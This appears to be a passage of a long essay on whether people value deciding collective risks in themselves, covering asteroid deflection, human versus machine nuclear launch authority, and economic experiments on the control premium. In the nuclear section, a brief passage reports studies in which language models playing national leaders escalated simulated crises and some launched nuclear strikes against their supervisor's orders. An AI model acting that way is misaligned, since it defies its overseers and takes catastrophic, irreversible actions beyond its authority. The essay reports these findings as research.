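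B's complaint is at least partly about the outcome. Its people are worse off under the eastward push than under either of the other plans, so they have reason to object no matter who orders it. They also have an outcome-based reason to want a vote, because they would use it to support pushing west. A's people have the same kind of reason to want to decide for themselves, since pushing west means 230,000 more expected deaths among them.

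To find out whether B also objects to the process, we have to keep the eastward push and change only who orders it. Suppose that in one version, A's government decides alone. In the other, B has a fair share of the votes in an assembly, which chooses the same push despite B's opposition. If B's people object equally to both decisions, they probably care only about the risk. If they object less to the assembly's decision, they may value having had a say, or they might prefer the assembly because it would be more likely to protect them next time.

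B might also complain that someone redirected the asteroid towards it. If the asteroid had been heading for B from the start, nobody would have done anything to B. Kendal and colleagues describe the view that letting an asteroid fall is merely an omission, while someone who moves it onto another place is to blame for the deaths there. This complaint isn't about the outcome or about having a say, and B could make it against an assembly in which it had voted as well as against A. A vote that B lost wouldn't answer the complaint, but B's consent might.

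Byers and colleagues say that imposing a deadly risk on a country without its consent would normally be illegal, because states don't have to make sacrifices for the greatest total benefit. A Security Council resolution might be the only legal way to impose such a risk. They add that even a government's consent might not be enough, since the people living under the asteroid's new path have human rights of their own.

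If the asteroid were large enough to cause a catastrophe wherever it landed, A and B would both want whatever plan was most likely to make it miss. That would be a much cleaner test, but it is much less likely. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could cause global destruction, strike about once every 500,000 years, and according to Byers and Boley, astronomers have already found well over 90% of those near the Earth. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 threatens a city, whose inhabitants could leave if they had years of warning. Byers and colleagues consider letting such an asteroid destroy the city if trying to deflect it would be more dangerous. So governments are most likely to face the asteroids that countries have most reason to disagree about.

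### The power to deflect is also a power to attack

People may also care who controls a deflection system because of what else its owner could do with it. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author Ostro argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who can push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. They thought this would be harder, but not vastly harder. They calculated, for example, that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit the Earth in 2070.

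They estimated that each century about one of the hundred or so large asteroids then known would come close enough to be used this way. But there were probably about 2,000 in all. Once astronomers had listed nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it into the Earth.

Sagan and Ostro put the odds that astronomers would discover a large asteroid on course for the Earth during the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000. A permanent deflection system that removed this risk completely would still make the world more dangerous if the chance of someone using it to cause an equally bad impact was more than 1 in 5,000 per century. They thought the real chance was probably much higher, given that people like Hitler and Stalin had come to power in modern states, and that technicians make mistakes. They recommended looking for asteroids first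 and building a deflection system only after finding one that was going to hit. They expected decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. Comets from the outer solar system with only a few months' warning were an exception, but Sagan and Ostro believed a defence against those was unaffordable anyway.

The risk of misuse gives someone who cares only about outcomes a strong reason to care who decides. Suppose a president and an international council are equally good at deflecting asteroids, but the president is ten times as likely to misuse the system. That person will prefer the council, even without valuing its control for its own sake. The same worry applies to an automatic system if its owners can change its instructions. A survey that found most people preferred the council would therefore be weak evidence that they value the process, unless respondents thought misuse was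 equally likely either way.

Kendal and colleagues say that practical difficulties have mostly discredited the fear that a country would aim an asteroid at an enemy. This does not address Sagan and Ostro's other worry, that someone might want to kill people indiscriminately and not care where the asteroid landed. Deflection equipment also has more ordinary military uses. A spacecraft built to ram an asteroid resembles an anti-satellite weapon, and a laser that can vaporise rock can damage a satellite.

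Governments have not entirely followed the advice to wait. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. But this single test falls far short of keeping a fleet of rockets ready, an idea that did not reassure Sagan and Ostro. They doubted that international controls would help, and called it "wildly unrealistic" at the time to expect the UN to keep sole control of the technology.

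### Whether planetary defence needs a world state

If existing institutions can't control such a system, perhaps a stronger one could. The political theorist Pavel Dufek argues that planetary defence can't work without a world state, meaning a global authority with the legitimate power to force countries to obey. Dufek, in *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, is not recommending a world state. He makes a conditional claim, which goes roughly as follows:

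1. Lasting planetary defence needs laws that bind everyone and take priority over less important matters.
2. When these laws conflict with others, somebody must be able to settle the conflict with authority.
3. International law consists of many overlapping and sometimes conflicting systems, and nobody stands above them all.
4. A loose network of cooperating states and agencies can't remove these conflicts.
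5. So if the world wants effective, stable and legitimate planetary defence, it needs a world state.

He doubts that such a state could be recognisably democratic. He argues that if governments treat asteroids as a threat to everyone's existence, different communities will have little room to govern themselves. He thinks people who want both planetary defence and global democracy should admit they may not be able to have both.

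The weakest premise is probably the one about what planetary defence needs. A single country with a good rocket can deflect an asteroid even if no other country obeys it. Byers and colleagues expect that nobody would oppose one or two states attempting a deflection that posed little or no risk to others. Where a deflection might endanger other countries, the Security Council can already issue binding orders, unless a permanent member vetoes them. Countries could also agree on rules before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid. Kendal and colleagues propose an agreement that would make some duties enforceable and leave some decisions to be made case by case.

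Dufek could reply that a powerful country might break any such agreement once its own cities were in danger. Byers and colleagues also ask whether a spacefaring state that wanted to protect itself would defer to the General Assembly. Dufek's argument is more persuasive for a permanent arsenal than for a single rescue. He thinks states should not try out loose legal arrangements on lasers and nuclear weapons, and Sagan and Ostro's fears support him. But if a world state controlled the arsenal, nobody outside it could stop it from misusing the weapons. Dufek traces the usual objection to a world state back to Immanuel Kant's fear of global despotism.

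Accepting a world state would mean giving up some control over the process in return for safety. People might refuse because they expect a world state to treat them badly, which is a fear about outcomes. Their refusal would therefore not by itself show that they valued governing themselves more than the extra safety.

### What people in Britain and America prefer

Researchers have rarely asked the public about asteroid defence. In February 2023, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 1,490 people in the UK and 1,481 in the US. Each person read about three imaginary deflection missions, one at a time, and rated their support for each on a scale from 1 to 5. The team, based at Cornell University, varied three features at random:

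- whether one country acted alone or several acted together
- whether the spacecraft rammed the asteroid or carried a nuclear explosive
- whether it launched early or late.

The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed support. A joint, non-nuclear, early mission scored about 3.99. Support fell by 0.56 points if one country acted alone, by 0.65 if the mission used a nuclear explosive, and by 0.59 if it launched late. All three effects were far too large to be due to chance.

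Melamed and colleagues' estimates suggest that a mission can keep more support than opposition without all three preferred features, although they conclude that it needs all three. An early, non-nuclear mission by one country would rate about 3.4 on average, which is mild support on a scale where 3 is neutral. People liked such a mission less than a joint one, but would rate it slightly above a joint mission that used a nuclear explosive, at about 3.3. The average for all missions by one country is lower, at about 2.8, because about half of them were also nuclear and about half launched late.

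Participants clearly preferred joint missions, but this might not be a preference about process. The missions they rated differed in who took part, with no guarantee that they were equally likely to succeed. Participants could reasonably have thought that several space agencies would have more money and better engineers than one, or that other countries would be less likely to see a joint mission as a threat. Someone who cares only about outcomes would prefer a joint mission for any of these reasons.

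Melamed and colleagues suggest that people may also like joint missions because countries share the cost, or because a larger coalition seems more legitimate, but they tested neither explanation. Participants did worry that other countries would leave the work to someone else, rating this concern about 3.9 out of 5 on average. This could be evidence that they didn't choose joint missions for efficiency, since they expected cooperation to be difficult. But it could also explain why they disliked acting alone, if they imagined their own country paying for everyone's protection.

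Acting together is also different from deciding together. One government could order a mission and invite others to supply rockets, or thirty governments could vote to have one country carry it out. The experiment varied only who took part in the mission, so it can't show which arrangement people would prefer. Participants also trusted scientists by far the most for information about planetary defence, but that doesn't mean they want scientists to decide.

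A better experiment would tell people that two missions had the same chance of success, the same cost to their country and the same risk to each country, and would vary only who gave the order. If people still preferred a joint decision, the researchers could measure how much safety they would give up for it. The researchers would also need to ask people outside Britain and America. Someone in Mozambique might have a very different view of who should give the order, because another country could push an asteroid onto a path over Mozambique.

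## Who decides on a nuclear launch

Unlike an asteroid impact, which happens unless someone prevents it, a nuclear launch happens only if someone orders it. Because the decision can itself cause the catastrophe, people have a reason to want a decision-maker who is reluctant to act, and many believe that humans are more reluctant than machines. An officer might doubt the alarm, think about the people who would die, or be afraid of making a terrible mistake. This reason is about outcomes, so it supports human control only while humans are less likely than machines to start a war, and it would support using a machine that was more reluctant than humans.

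### What Petrov did

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, attributed the warning to a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve far more.

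The Petrov incident shows that a human can catch a machine's mistake when the stakes are very high. It doesn't show that humans make fewer mistakes than machines, since it is a single case that became famous because it ended well. If the missiles had been real, the same doubt would have been an error. Engineers could also give a machine Petrov's rule about small attacks. The incident also has little to do with popular control, because nobody had elected Petrov. People admire him for helping to prevent a war, but we can't infer from this whether they would have minded a machine dismissing the same alarm.

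Schwartz and Horowitz mention the worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might just trust the computer. Evidence also suggests that human reluctance to launch is fragile. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans about a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. In later experiments, Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and their colleagues offered both strikes alongside the option of not striking. Some people who had rejected a strike when it was the only alternative to not striking now chose the smaller one, apparently because it looked good next to the larger. Political scientist Sharon Weiner found that more people declined to launch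 when "don't launch" was listed as an option.

The survey respondents were members of the public, and a president might be more careful. But if presidents are at all like them, how much they hesitate depends partly on how advisers write the list.

Machines haven't done well either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. AI has improved a great deal since, and a chatbot playing a president differs from a real launch system. Whether humans or machines are more reluctant to launch is a factual question, and the answer may change.

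### A machine as reluctant as a human

To test whether people want a human only because of a human's reluctance to launch, we can imagine a machine that matches a careful officer. It is as likely as the officer to launch by mistake, and as likely to hold fire when launching would be right by whatever standard the reader accepts. Foreign governments can't tell which is on duty, so both deter an attack equally well. Hackers can't get into the machine, and nobody will use it for anything else.

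Someone who wants the officer only because humans hesitate should now have no preference, so anyone who still prefers the officer has another reason, perhaps one of the arguments about dignity and responsibility from the debate over autonomous weapons.

Now suppose the officer has a 1% chance per decade of launching by mistake, the machine has a 0.5% chance, and a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people. Keeping the officer adds 500,000 expected deaths per decade. A person who prefers the officer in the equal-outcome test could still find it absurd to accept that many expected deaths to keep the officer.

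The phrase "when launching would be right" implies that launching is sometimes right, but some people think it never is. In 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States condemned retaliation against an enemy's cities even after an attack on American ones. For people who go further and reject every launch, the best launch system is one that secretly doesn't work. They could still take the equal-outcome test, but they would be choosing between a human and a machine that were equally likely to do something terrible. Some might prefer the machine, so that no human has to do it.

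### A machine that can only block a launch

A machine could be allowed to block a launch that humans had ordered, for instance when its sensors detected no attack, but not to order one itself.

Suppose that during a false alarm a president would wrongly order a launch 1% of the time, a machine would wrongly approve one 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

| Who can launch | Chance of a mistaken launch |
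|---|---|
| President alone | 1% |
| Machine alone | 1% |
| Either of them | 1.99% |
| President, unless the machine blocks it | 0.01% |

The mistakes might not be independent in practice. If a faulty satellite always caused the machine to make the same mistake as the president, requiring both to agree would not prevent a mistaken launch. The requirement also makes it more likely that a real attack gets no response. If the president and the machine would each independently hold fire by mistake in 5% of real attacks, the chance of no response rises from 5% to 9.75%. An enemy who knew this might be a little more tempted to attack.

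Fear of accidental war is therefore mainly a reason to oppose the machine that can launch, and may be a reason to want the one that can block a launch. But someone who thinks machines should never decide such matters has to oppose both, since the blocking machine also overrules a human on a question of life and death. Asking people about both machines would help distinguish these views.

This case wouldn't perfectly separate concern for process from concern for outcomes, because a person might oppose the blocking machine out of concern for deterrence or because they object to anyone overruling an elected president. To check for this, a researcher could replace the machine with a judge who would block exactly the same launches. If people accept the judge but not the machine, they probably care that a human decides.

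Some arguments about process don't count against the blocking machine. Sparrow wants someone to take responsibility for each killing, and a human has ordered every launch that this machine allows. Leveringhaus values the soldier's power to refuse, and the machine adds another chance to stop a launch. An argument from self-government might still apply, since the machine can overrule the person voters chose, but that argument is much weaker if the voters approved the machine.

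During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that, once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. The system therefore determined whether the leadership or this official made the final decision to launch.

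### What people expect from a launch machine

Some strategists see human reluctance as a weakness. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can strike back is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve. Handing the launch decision to a machine can similarly make a leader's threat more convincing, which is an outcome-based reason to give up human control.

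Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats work. In September 2023 they asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Participants then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. About half were told that Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, and the rest that a computer would.

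If a computer was in charge, participants thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat and over 13 points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Most of the results held, but the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

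In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz tried this milder wording on 117 British members of parliament, each of whom read both versions. The MPs put the risk of accidental use at about 26% with Putin in charge and 28% with a computer in charge, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was in charge. The researchers suggest that MPs may trust governments to test such a system properly, but may also feel less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

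These results don't show whether the participants valued human control for its own sake. The researchers asked what would happen rather than who should decide, and the human in the story was an invader threatening to bomb them. But the 13-point gap suggests that an equal-outcome test on nuclear launches would be hard to run with members of the public, because they already believe a machine is much more likely to cause an accident. MPs might be better participants. If they objected to a launch machine but expected a human to cause about as many accidents, fear of accidents wouldn't explain much of their objection.

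### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the strongest case for guardianship, meaning rule by a small group chosen for superior knowledge or virtue, because few subjects are as complicated and none has such enormous consequences. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he argued that guardians should not rule even on nuclear weapons. He set out much of the argument in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture adapted from the book.

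Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public good. Dahl saw no reason to think nuclear planners were better than other people at deciding whether to retaliate after losing their own cities or when surrender would be better than war. Their training might even dull their moral sense.

He also doubted their practical judgment. The United States had fitted several warheads to each missile and, as critics had predicted, the Soviet Union had copied the idea, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the American centre that would warn of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply.

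Dahl adds that some choices have no expert answer, such as whether to accept a higher chance of a less deadly war. Suppose one strategy has a 10% chance of leading to a war that kills every American, and another has a 30% chance of leading to a war that kills a quarter of them. The second strategy kills fewer people on average, 7.5% of the population instead of 10%, but it makes war three times as likely. Whether only the average matters is a moral question, and a physicist is no better qualified to answer it than a farmer.

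Most of these are reasons to expect bad results from guardians, and so is Dahl's fear that power would corrupt them. An instrumentalist could accept them all. But Dahl prefers ideal democracy even to ideal guardianship, because under guardianship only the guardians are free to help make the laws they live under. This seems to be a claim about process, since ideal guardians would presumably govern well.

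He distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back, from alienated authority, which they have given up for good. In a passage of the book quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, he says that Americans have turned nuclear decisions over to a small group. He doubts they could recapture "a control that in fact we have never had".

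Dahl says that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes, but this is much less true of nuclear war than of taxes. As evidence that experts are no better than anyone else, he cites experiments in which rewording a choice between risks changed what people chose, and sophisticated participants were swayed as easily as naive ones. This undermines the experts' claim to rule, but it gives no reason to expect better decisions from the public. If both are equally bad at judging risks, the case for public control has to rest on something other than outcomes, such as the freedom to take part.

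Foreign Policy in Focus objects that Dahl treats nuclear weapons as something society must adapt to rather than abolish, which makes his proposals for involving citizens look like tinkering. But citizens could use those proposals to decide whether to abolish the weapons, and if a few leaders imposed abolition on everyone else, that would still be guardianship.

### Scarry's thermonuclear monarchy

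Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the American system for launching nuclear weapons violates the Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a president can launch a nuclear attack without asking Congress. She also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading control over military force among the whole population. Governments used to need many people willing to fight, and those people could refuse, but nuclear weapons let a few people kill millions without anyone else's help. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports her view that such "out of ratio" weapons are essentially ungovernable.

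Requiring many people to agree makes war less likely if most people are reluctant to fight, which is an outcome reason. It also gives people a say in whether they go to war, which is a process reason because it holds whatever they decide. The two reasons would support different arrangements if the public were more willing to go to war than the president. That is plausible, since about 59% of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's study said they would support a president who ordered the strike on Iran. Someone who wanted a congressional vote only to make war less likely would have to reconsider if Congress became more willing to launch than the president.

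"Bomb Control", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticises Scarry for overlooking long struggles over nuclear policy inside the US government, giving little credit to American arms-control efforts since 1946, and apparently making no use of standard works, including Dahl's. George Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2010, had already criticised a similar argument by the historian Garry Wills. Perkovich suggested that memories of Pearl Harbor and rivalry with the Soviet Union might have concentrated power in the presidency even without the bomb. If so, abolishing nuclear weapons might not return that power to Congress.

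Scarry's legal argument also can't settle the moral question. Americans could amend their constitution to let the president order a nuclear launch alone, and anyone who thought that this power still wronged people would need a reason that didn't depend on the Constitution.

### One human is not the public

According to van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the executive decides on nuclear use in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, as in the United States. Usually one person makes the decision, and at most a handful of officials, mostly military, can check it. A country can therefore have complete human control over its nuclear weapons but very little democratic control.

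| Arrangement | Does a human decide at the time? | Do citizens have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| President decides alone | Yes | Only by electing the president |
| Congress must approve a first strike | Yes | Through many representatives |
| Submarine captain follows a dead leader's sealed orders | Only whether to obey | Hardly, since the orders are secret |
| Machine follows a rule that voters approved | No | Yes, on the rule |

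The usual argument for letting one person decide is that missiles can arrive within minutes. Van Buuren replies that only retaliation has to be fast. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. That is long enough to consult some members of Congress. Even retaliation can often wait, because missiles on submarines should survive an attack. India, for example, plans to retaliate only after a delay.

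If leaders wait, an attack on the capital might kill every elected leader, and an unelected officer would then have to decide. Van Buuren sees a paradox in this, because ensuring that an elected leader decides means deciding before the missiles land, which leaves no time to consult anyone else. British prime ministers partly avoid the problem by writing letters of last resort, sealed orders that submarine captains open after a nuclear attack. But voters never learn what the letters say, so they can't hold a prime minister to account for them.

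Elections don't give voters much of a say either. A candidate who would threaten to use nuclear weapons but never use them has to sound just like one who would, because admitting the bluff would make the threat stop working. An automatic system, by contrast, deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so the government would have reason to publish the system's rule, and citizens could debate it. But citizens who wanted to threaten retaliation without carrying it out couldn't have that policy, because the system would retaliate whenever the rule required it.

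Even full control by a country's own citizens would leave out the foreigners its weapons might kill. Van Buuren concludes that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, since so many of the people affected have no vote. The philosopher Cheneval would give the weapons to an authority above individual states, but mainly because he expects this to reduce the risk of war in the long run. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives reasons based on both outcomes and process. Secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians in Polynesia to radiation from nuclear tests. The article also argues that anyone who cares about democracy can't exempt what is probably the most important decision a state can make from democratic control.

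### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Britain and France have made similar commitments. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

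In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that both governments want a human involved before either starts a major military operation. He did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this human involvement would work. Involvement is also weaker than control, because an officer who approved a machine's plan within seconds might count as involved.

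These commitments concern who takes the final step, but AI can shape a decision long before that. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said AI is now "integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse huge amounts of data, according to Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association. Kimball argues in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that AI in nuclear operations will probably make miscalculation more likely by weakening human control. This reason is about outcomes, and the UN resolution's concern with risk suggests the same kind of reason. Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control but, like Bessent, gave no reason.

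The form of the agreements suggests that governments value human control at least partly for its outcomes, because each wants a promise from the other. Americans might value controlling their own weapons for its own sake, but that would give them little reason to care whether an officer or a machine controls China's. They have an obvious reason to care if they think the machine is more likely to attack them by mistake. They might also think that being killed by a machine is an extra wrong, but diplomats are unlikely to be bargaining over that.

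None of these commitments gives the public a larger say. The American policy keeps humans involved in carrying out the president's decision, but it lets the president make that decision alone.

### What Americans say about launch authority

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,500 Americans about the rules for using nuclear weapons. Among the general public, 56% wanted far stricter launch conditions than current policy sets, as did 55% of veterans and serving members of the military. About a third of those who wanted stricter conditions also wanted someone besides the president to have oversight.

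That is only about 19% of the general public. Most people who wanted change seem to have cared more about when a president may launch than about who else should agree. In the same survey, 83% said that launching another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live should never be legal. This is hard to reconcile with the support for bombing Iran in Sagan and Valentino's study, unless many people accept a rule in general but abandon it when American soldiers are in danger.

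Even the 19% may value a shared decision only because they expect a second person to stop a reckless president.

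## Experiments on the value people place on deciding

More survey questions would probably not settle why some people want a second person to approve a nuclear launch. Economists have tried another approach, using small sums of money. They work out how much money a decision right should earn someone, then see whether that person gives up more than this to keep it. The extra amount is called the control premium.

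### Putting a price on a decision right

Most later researchers copy the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), where "intrinsic value" means final value. Participants play in pairs, a principal and an agent, and each pair has a project that may succeed or fail. Whoever holds the decision right chooses how much effort to put in and which of two versions of the project to pursue, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. Effort is a number from 0 to 100 that sets the percentage chance of success, and a higher number costs more. The principal starts with the decision right.

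1. The agent privately states how much effort he will put in if he gets to decide.
2. Without seeing his number, the principal sets a minimum. If his number reaches it, he decides. Otherwise she does.
3. The principal chooses her own effort, in case she keeps the right.
4. The researchers turn her choices into two lotteries. The control lottery has the chances and payments she faces if she decides. The delegation lottery has those she faces if the agent only just meets her minimum.
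5. Later, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. Nobody tells her where the lotteries came from, and they are mixed in with those from nine other rounds.

A principal who understands the rules sets the minimum at the point where keeping the decision and handing it over are equally good to her, counting whatever she gets from being in charge. With a lower minimum, she would sometimes hand over the decision when she would rather keep it, and with a higher one, she would sometimes keep it when she would rather hand it over. When she prices the lotteries later, nobody is in charge, so if she puts a higher price on the delegation lottery, the difference is what being in charge was worth to her.

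In one of the games, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if she decides and 190 if the agent decides. A failed project pays her 100. Suppose Clara is a principal who values lotteries at their average payment. If she decides, her best choice of effort is 60, which costs her 36 points. If the agent decides, he bears the cost of effort.

| Who decides | Chance of success | Clara's payment if it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
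|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Agent, with an effort of 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Agent, with an effort of 60 | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

If Clara cared only about money, she would set her minimum at 40. Suppose she instead sets it at 60, and later prices the control lottery at 136 points and the delegation lottery at 154. Her control premium is then 18 points, which is about 13% of the value of the control lottery and roughly one Swiss franc at the experiment's exchange rate.

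Real participants may dislike risk, but this affects the prices they put on both lotteries. Each lottery also includes a payment to another person, so a generous principal can take that payment into account when pricing either one.

Bartling and colleagues report results for 69 principals, most of them students in Zurich. On average, the principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than the control lotteries. The premium was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%, and the average premium was positive in all ten games.

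The researchers also checked other explanations. People who were more afraid of losses did not have larger premiums. Principals did not seem to believe they could bring themselves luck either, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payments.

I think a habit of bargaining is a more serious worry. In ordinary life, asking for more effort often gets more effort. In the experiment, the agent never saw the minimum, so a high one could not make him work harder. The instructions explained how to choose a minimum, and principals could revise their choices after seeing the consequences. But the choices of anyone who still bargained out of habit would look the same as those of someone who valued being in charge.

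Freundt and colleagues let people pay to choose between two equally good lotteries, a method that leaves no room for bargaining of this kind. Among 1,422 people online, the average premium was about 5% of what the lotteries were worth. This supports the claim that some people value choosing for its own sake, though it suggests a smaller value, perhaps because there was less to decide. Preferences varied widely, with about 54% willing to pay to choose, 19% unwilling to pay anything, and 27% willing to pay to have somebody else choose.

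### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, studied whether people would rather depend on their own performance than on someone else's. Participants previewed questions from a quiz they would take and from a different quiz that a partner would take, and estimated the chance that each question would be answered correctly. They then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if they got a certain question on their own quiz right and one that paid $20 if their partner got a certain question on the other quiz right.

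Overconfidence would make people bet on themselves too often, but their estimates should already reflect it. Based on those estimates, people who wanted only money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. On average, participants gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

The 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, with 108 participants, reports a smaller gap for its three main conditions, 59.9% against 56.3%. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves about 66% of the time, although their own estimates favoured doing so only 54% of the time. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, nearly everyone took the better bet. The average participant would give up between three and six percentage points of the chance of winning, depending on the estimation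 method, to depend on themselves. Ana, who accepts two extra percentage points of risk to have a council decide, gives up less than that average.

But most people did not clearly give up anything. By the stricter count, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent rule had no premium, 18 had a positive one and six had a negative one.

People might also bet on themselves because they know less about their partner and trust their estimate of the partner's chances less. To test this, the researchers gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had previously answered the question correctly. The average premium for individuals did not fall, but across all choices the effect nearly disappeared in the group with the most information. That group had only 26 people, so the evidence is weak either way.

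People who bet on themselves in the quiz also have to answer the question, so the quiz measures something slightly different from a wish to decide. Betting on yourself is more like wanting your own country's engineers to fly the deflection mission than wanting a vote on whether to launch it.

### What people want from deciding

A person might want to keep a decision right for various reasons. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, distinguish three:

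- **Independence:** not wanting to be affected by another person's decision.
- **Power:** wanting to decide for other people or affect what they get.
- **Self-reliance:** wanting to carry out your own decision.

They repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with different kinds of agent. When the agent was human, all of these motives could add to the premium. When the agent was a computer program and no other person was involved, only self-reliance could. In a further version, the program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing but receive the agent's payment. Independence could not add to the premium there, because no other person could decide for the principal, but the principal could still have power over that person's earnings.

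The researchers could then separate the motives by subtraction. For example, the premium with the program and the passive person, minus the premium with the program alone, gives the value of power. The results for 274 principals, in points, were:

| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only self-reliance clearly differed from zero. The negative figures for Japan are weak evidence that people there slightly disliked independence and power.

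This surprised the researchers, who had expected all of the motives to matter. The result calls for some caution because self-reliance is measured as whatever premium remains when no other person is involved. If principals set high minimums out of a habit of bargaining, even with a program, the mistake adds to measured self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues did check whether principals just disliked leaving things to chance, and found no significant effect.

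Other experiments have also produced conflicting results about independence. Freundt and colleagues found that the average premium fell by half when a coin toss would replace the other person's choice, which suggests that many people mind another person choosing for them. Ferreira and colleagues mention an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel that found independence mattered and power did not. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that people value power over others for its own sake.

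Why people value deciding matters for collective decisions. If they mainly want to carry out their own decisions, a vote on asteroid defence gives them little of what they want, because one vote among billions almost never decides the outcome. A citizen would then lose almost none of this value if a machine replaced the council. The council's members would lose more, and a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would lose the most.

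If people mainly want independence from other people's decisions, they have a reason to object to that president, but the same reason could lead them to prefer a machine that nobody controls. Wanting an equal say isn't quite the same as any of these motives.

### Deciding in pairs

Groups such as governments and councils make most decisions about collective risks, and they may value decision rights differently from individuals. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), whose paper is also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and 30 teams of two. Team members could message each other without a time limit but had to agree on every choice. The researchers expected teams to have a smaller premium because earlier work had found that groups care more about earnings and less about procedures.

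The overall averages did not seem to support the prediction. Individuals had an average premium of 17.0%, almost the same as in Zurich, and teams had one of 17.6%. Afterwards, the researchers asked each team member whether they had felt excluded from the team's decisions or had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both members answered no to both questions. These teams had an average premium of 8.6%, and in four of the ten games their premium was too small to distinguish from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one member answered yes to at least one question, and the average premium was 38.7%.

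If conflict causes the higher premium, a council whose members get on well might hand a decision to someone better qualified with little regret, while a divided council would resist doing so, even though it probably has more to gain. For instance, when a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes a resolution, the Council may be unable to act but still not want anyone else to act in its place.

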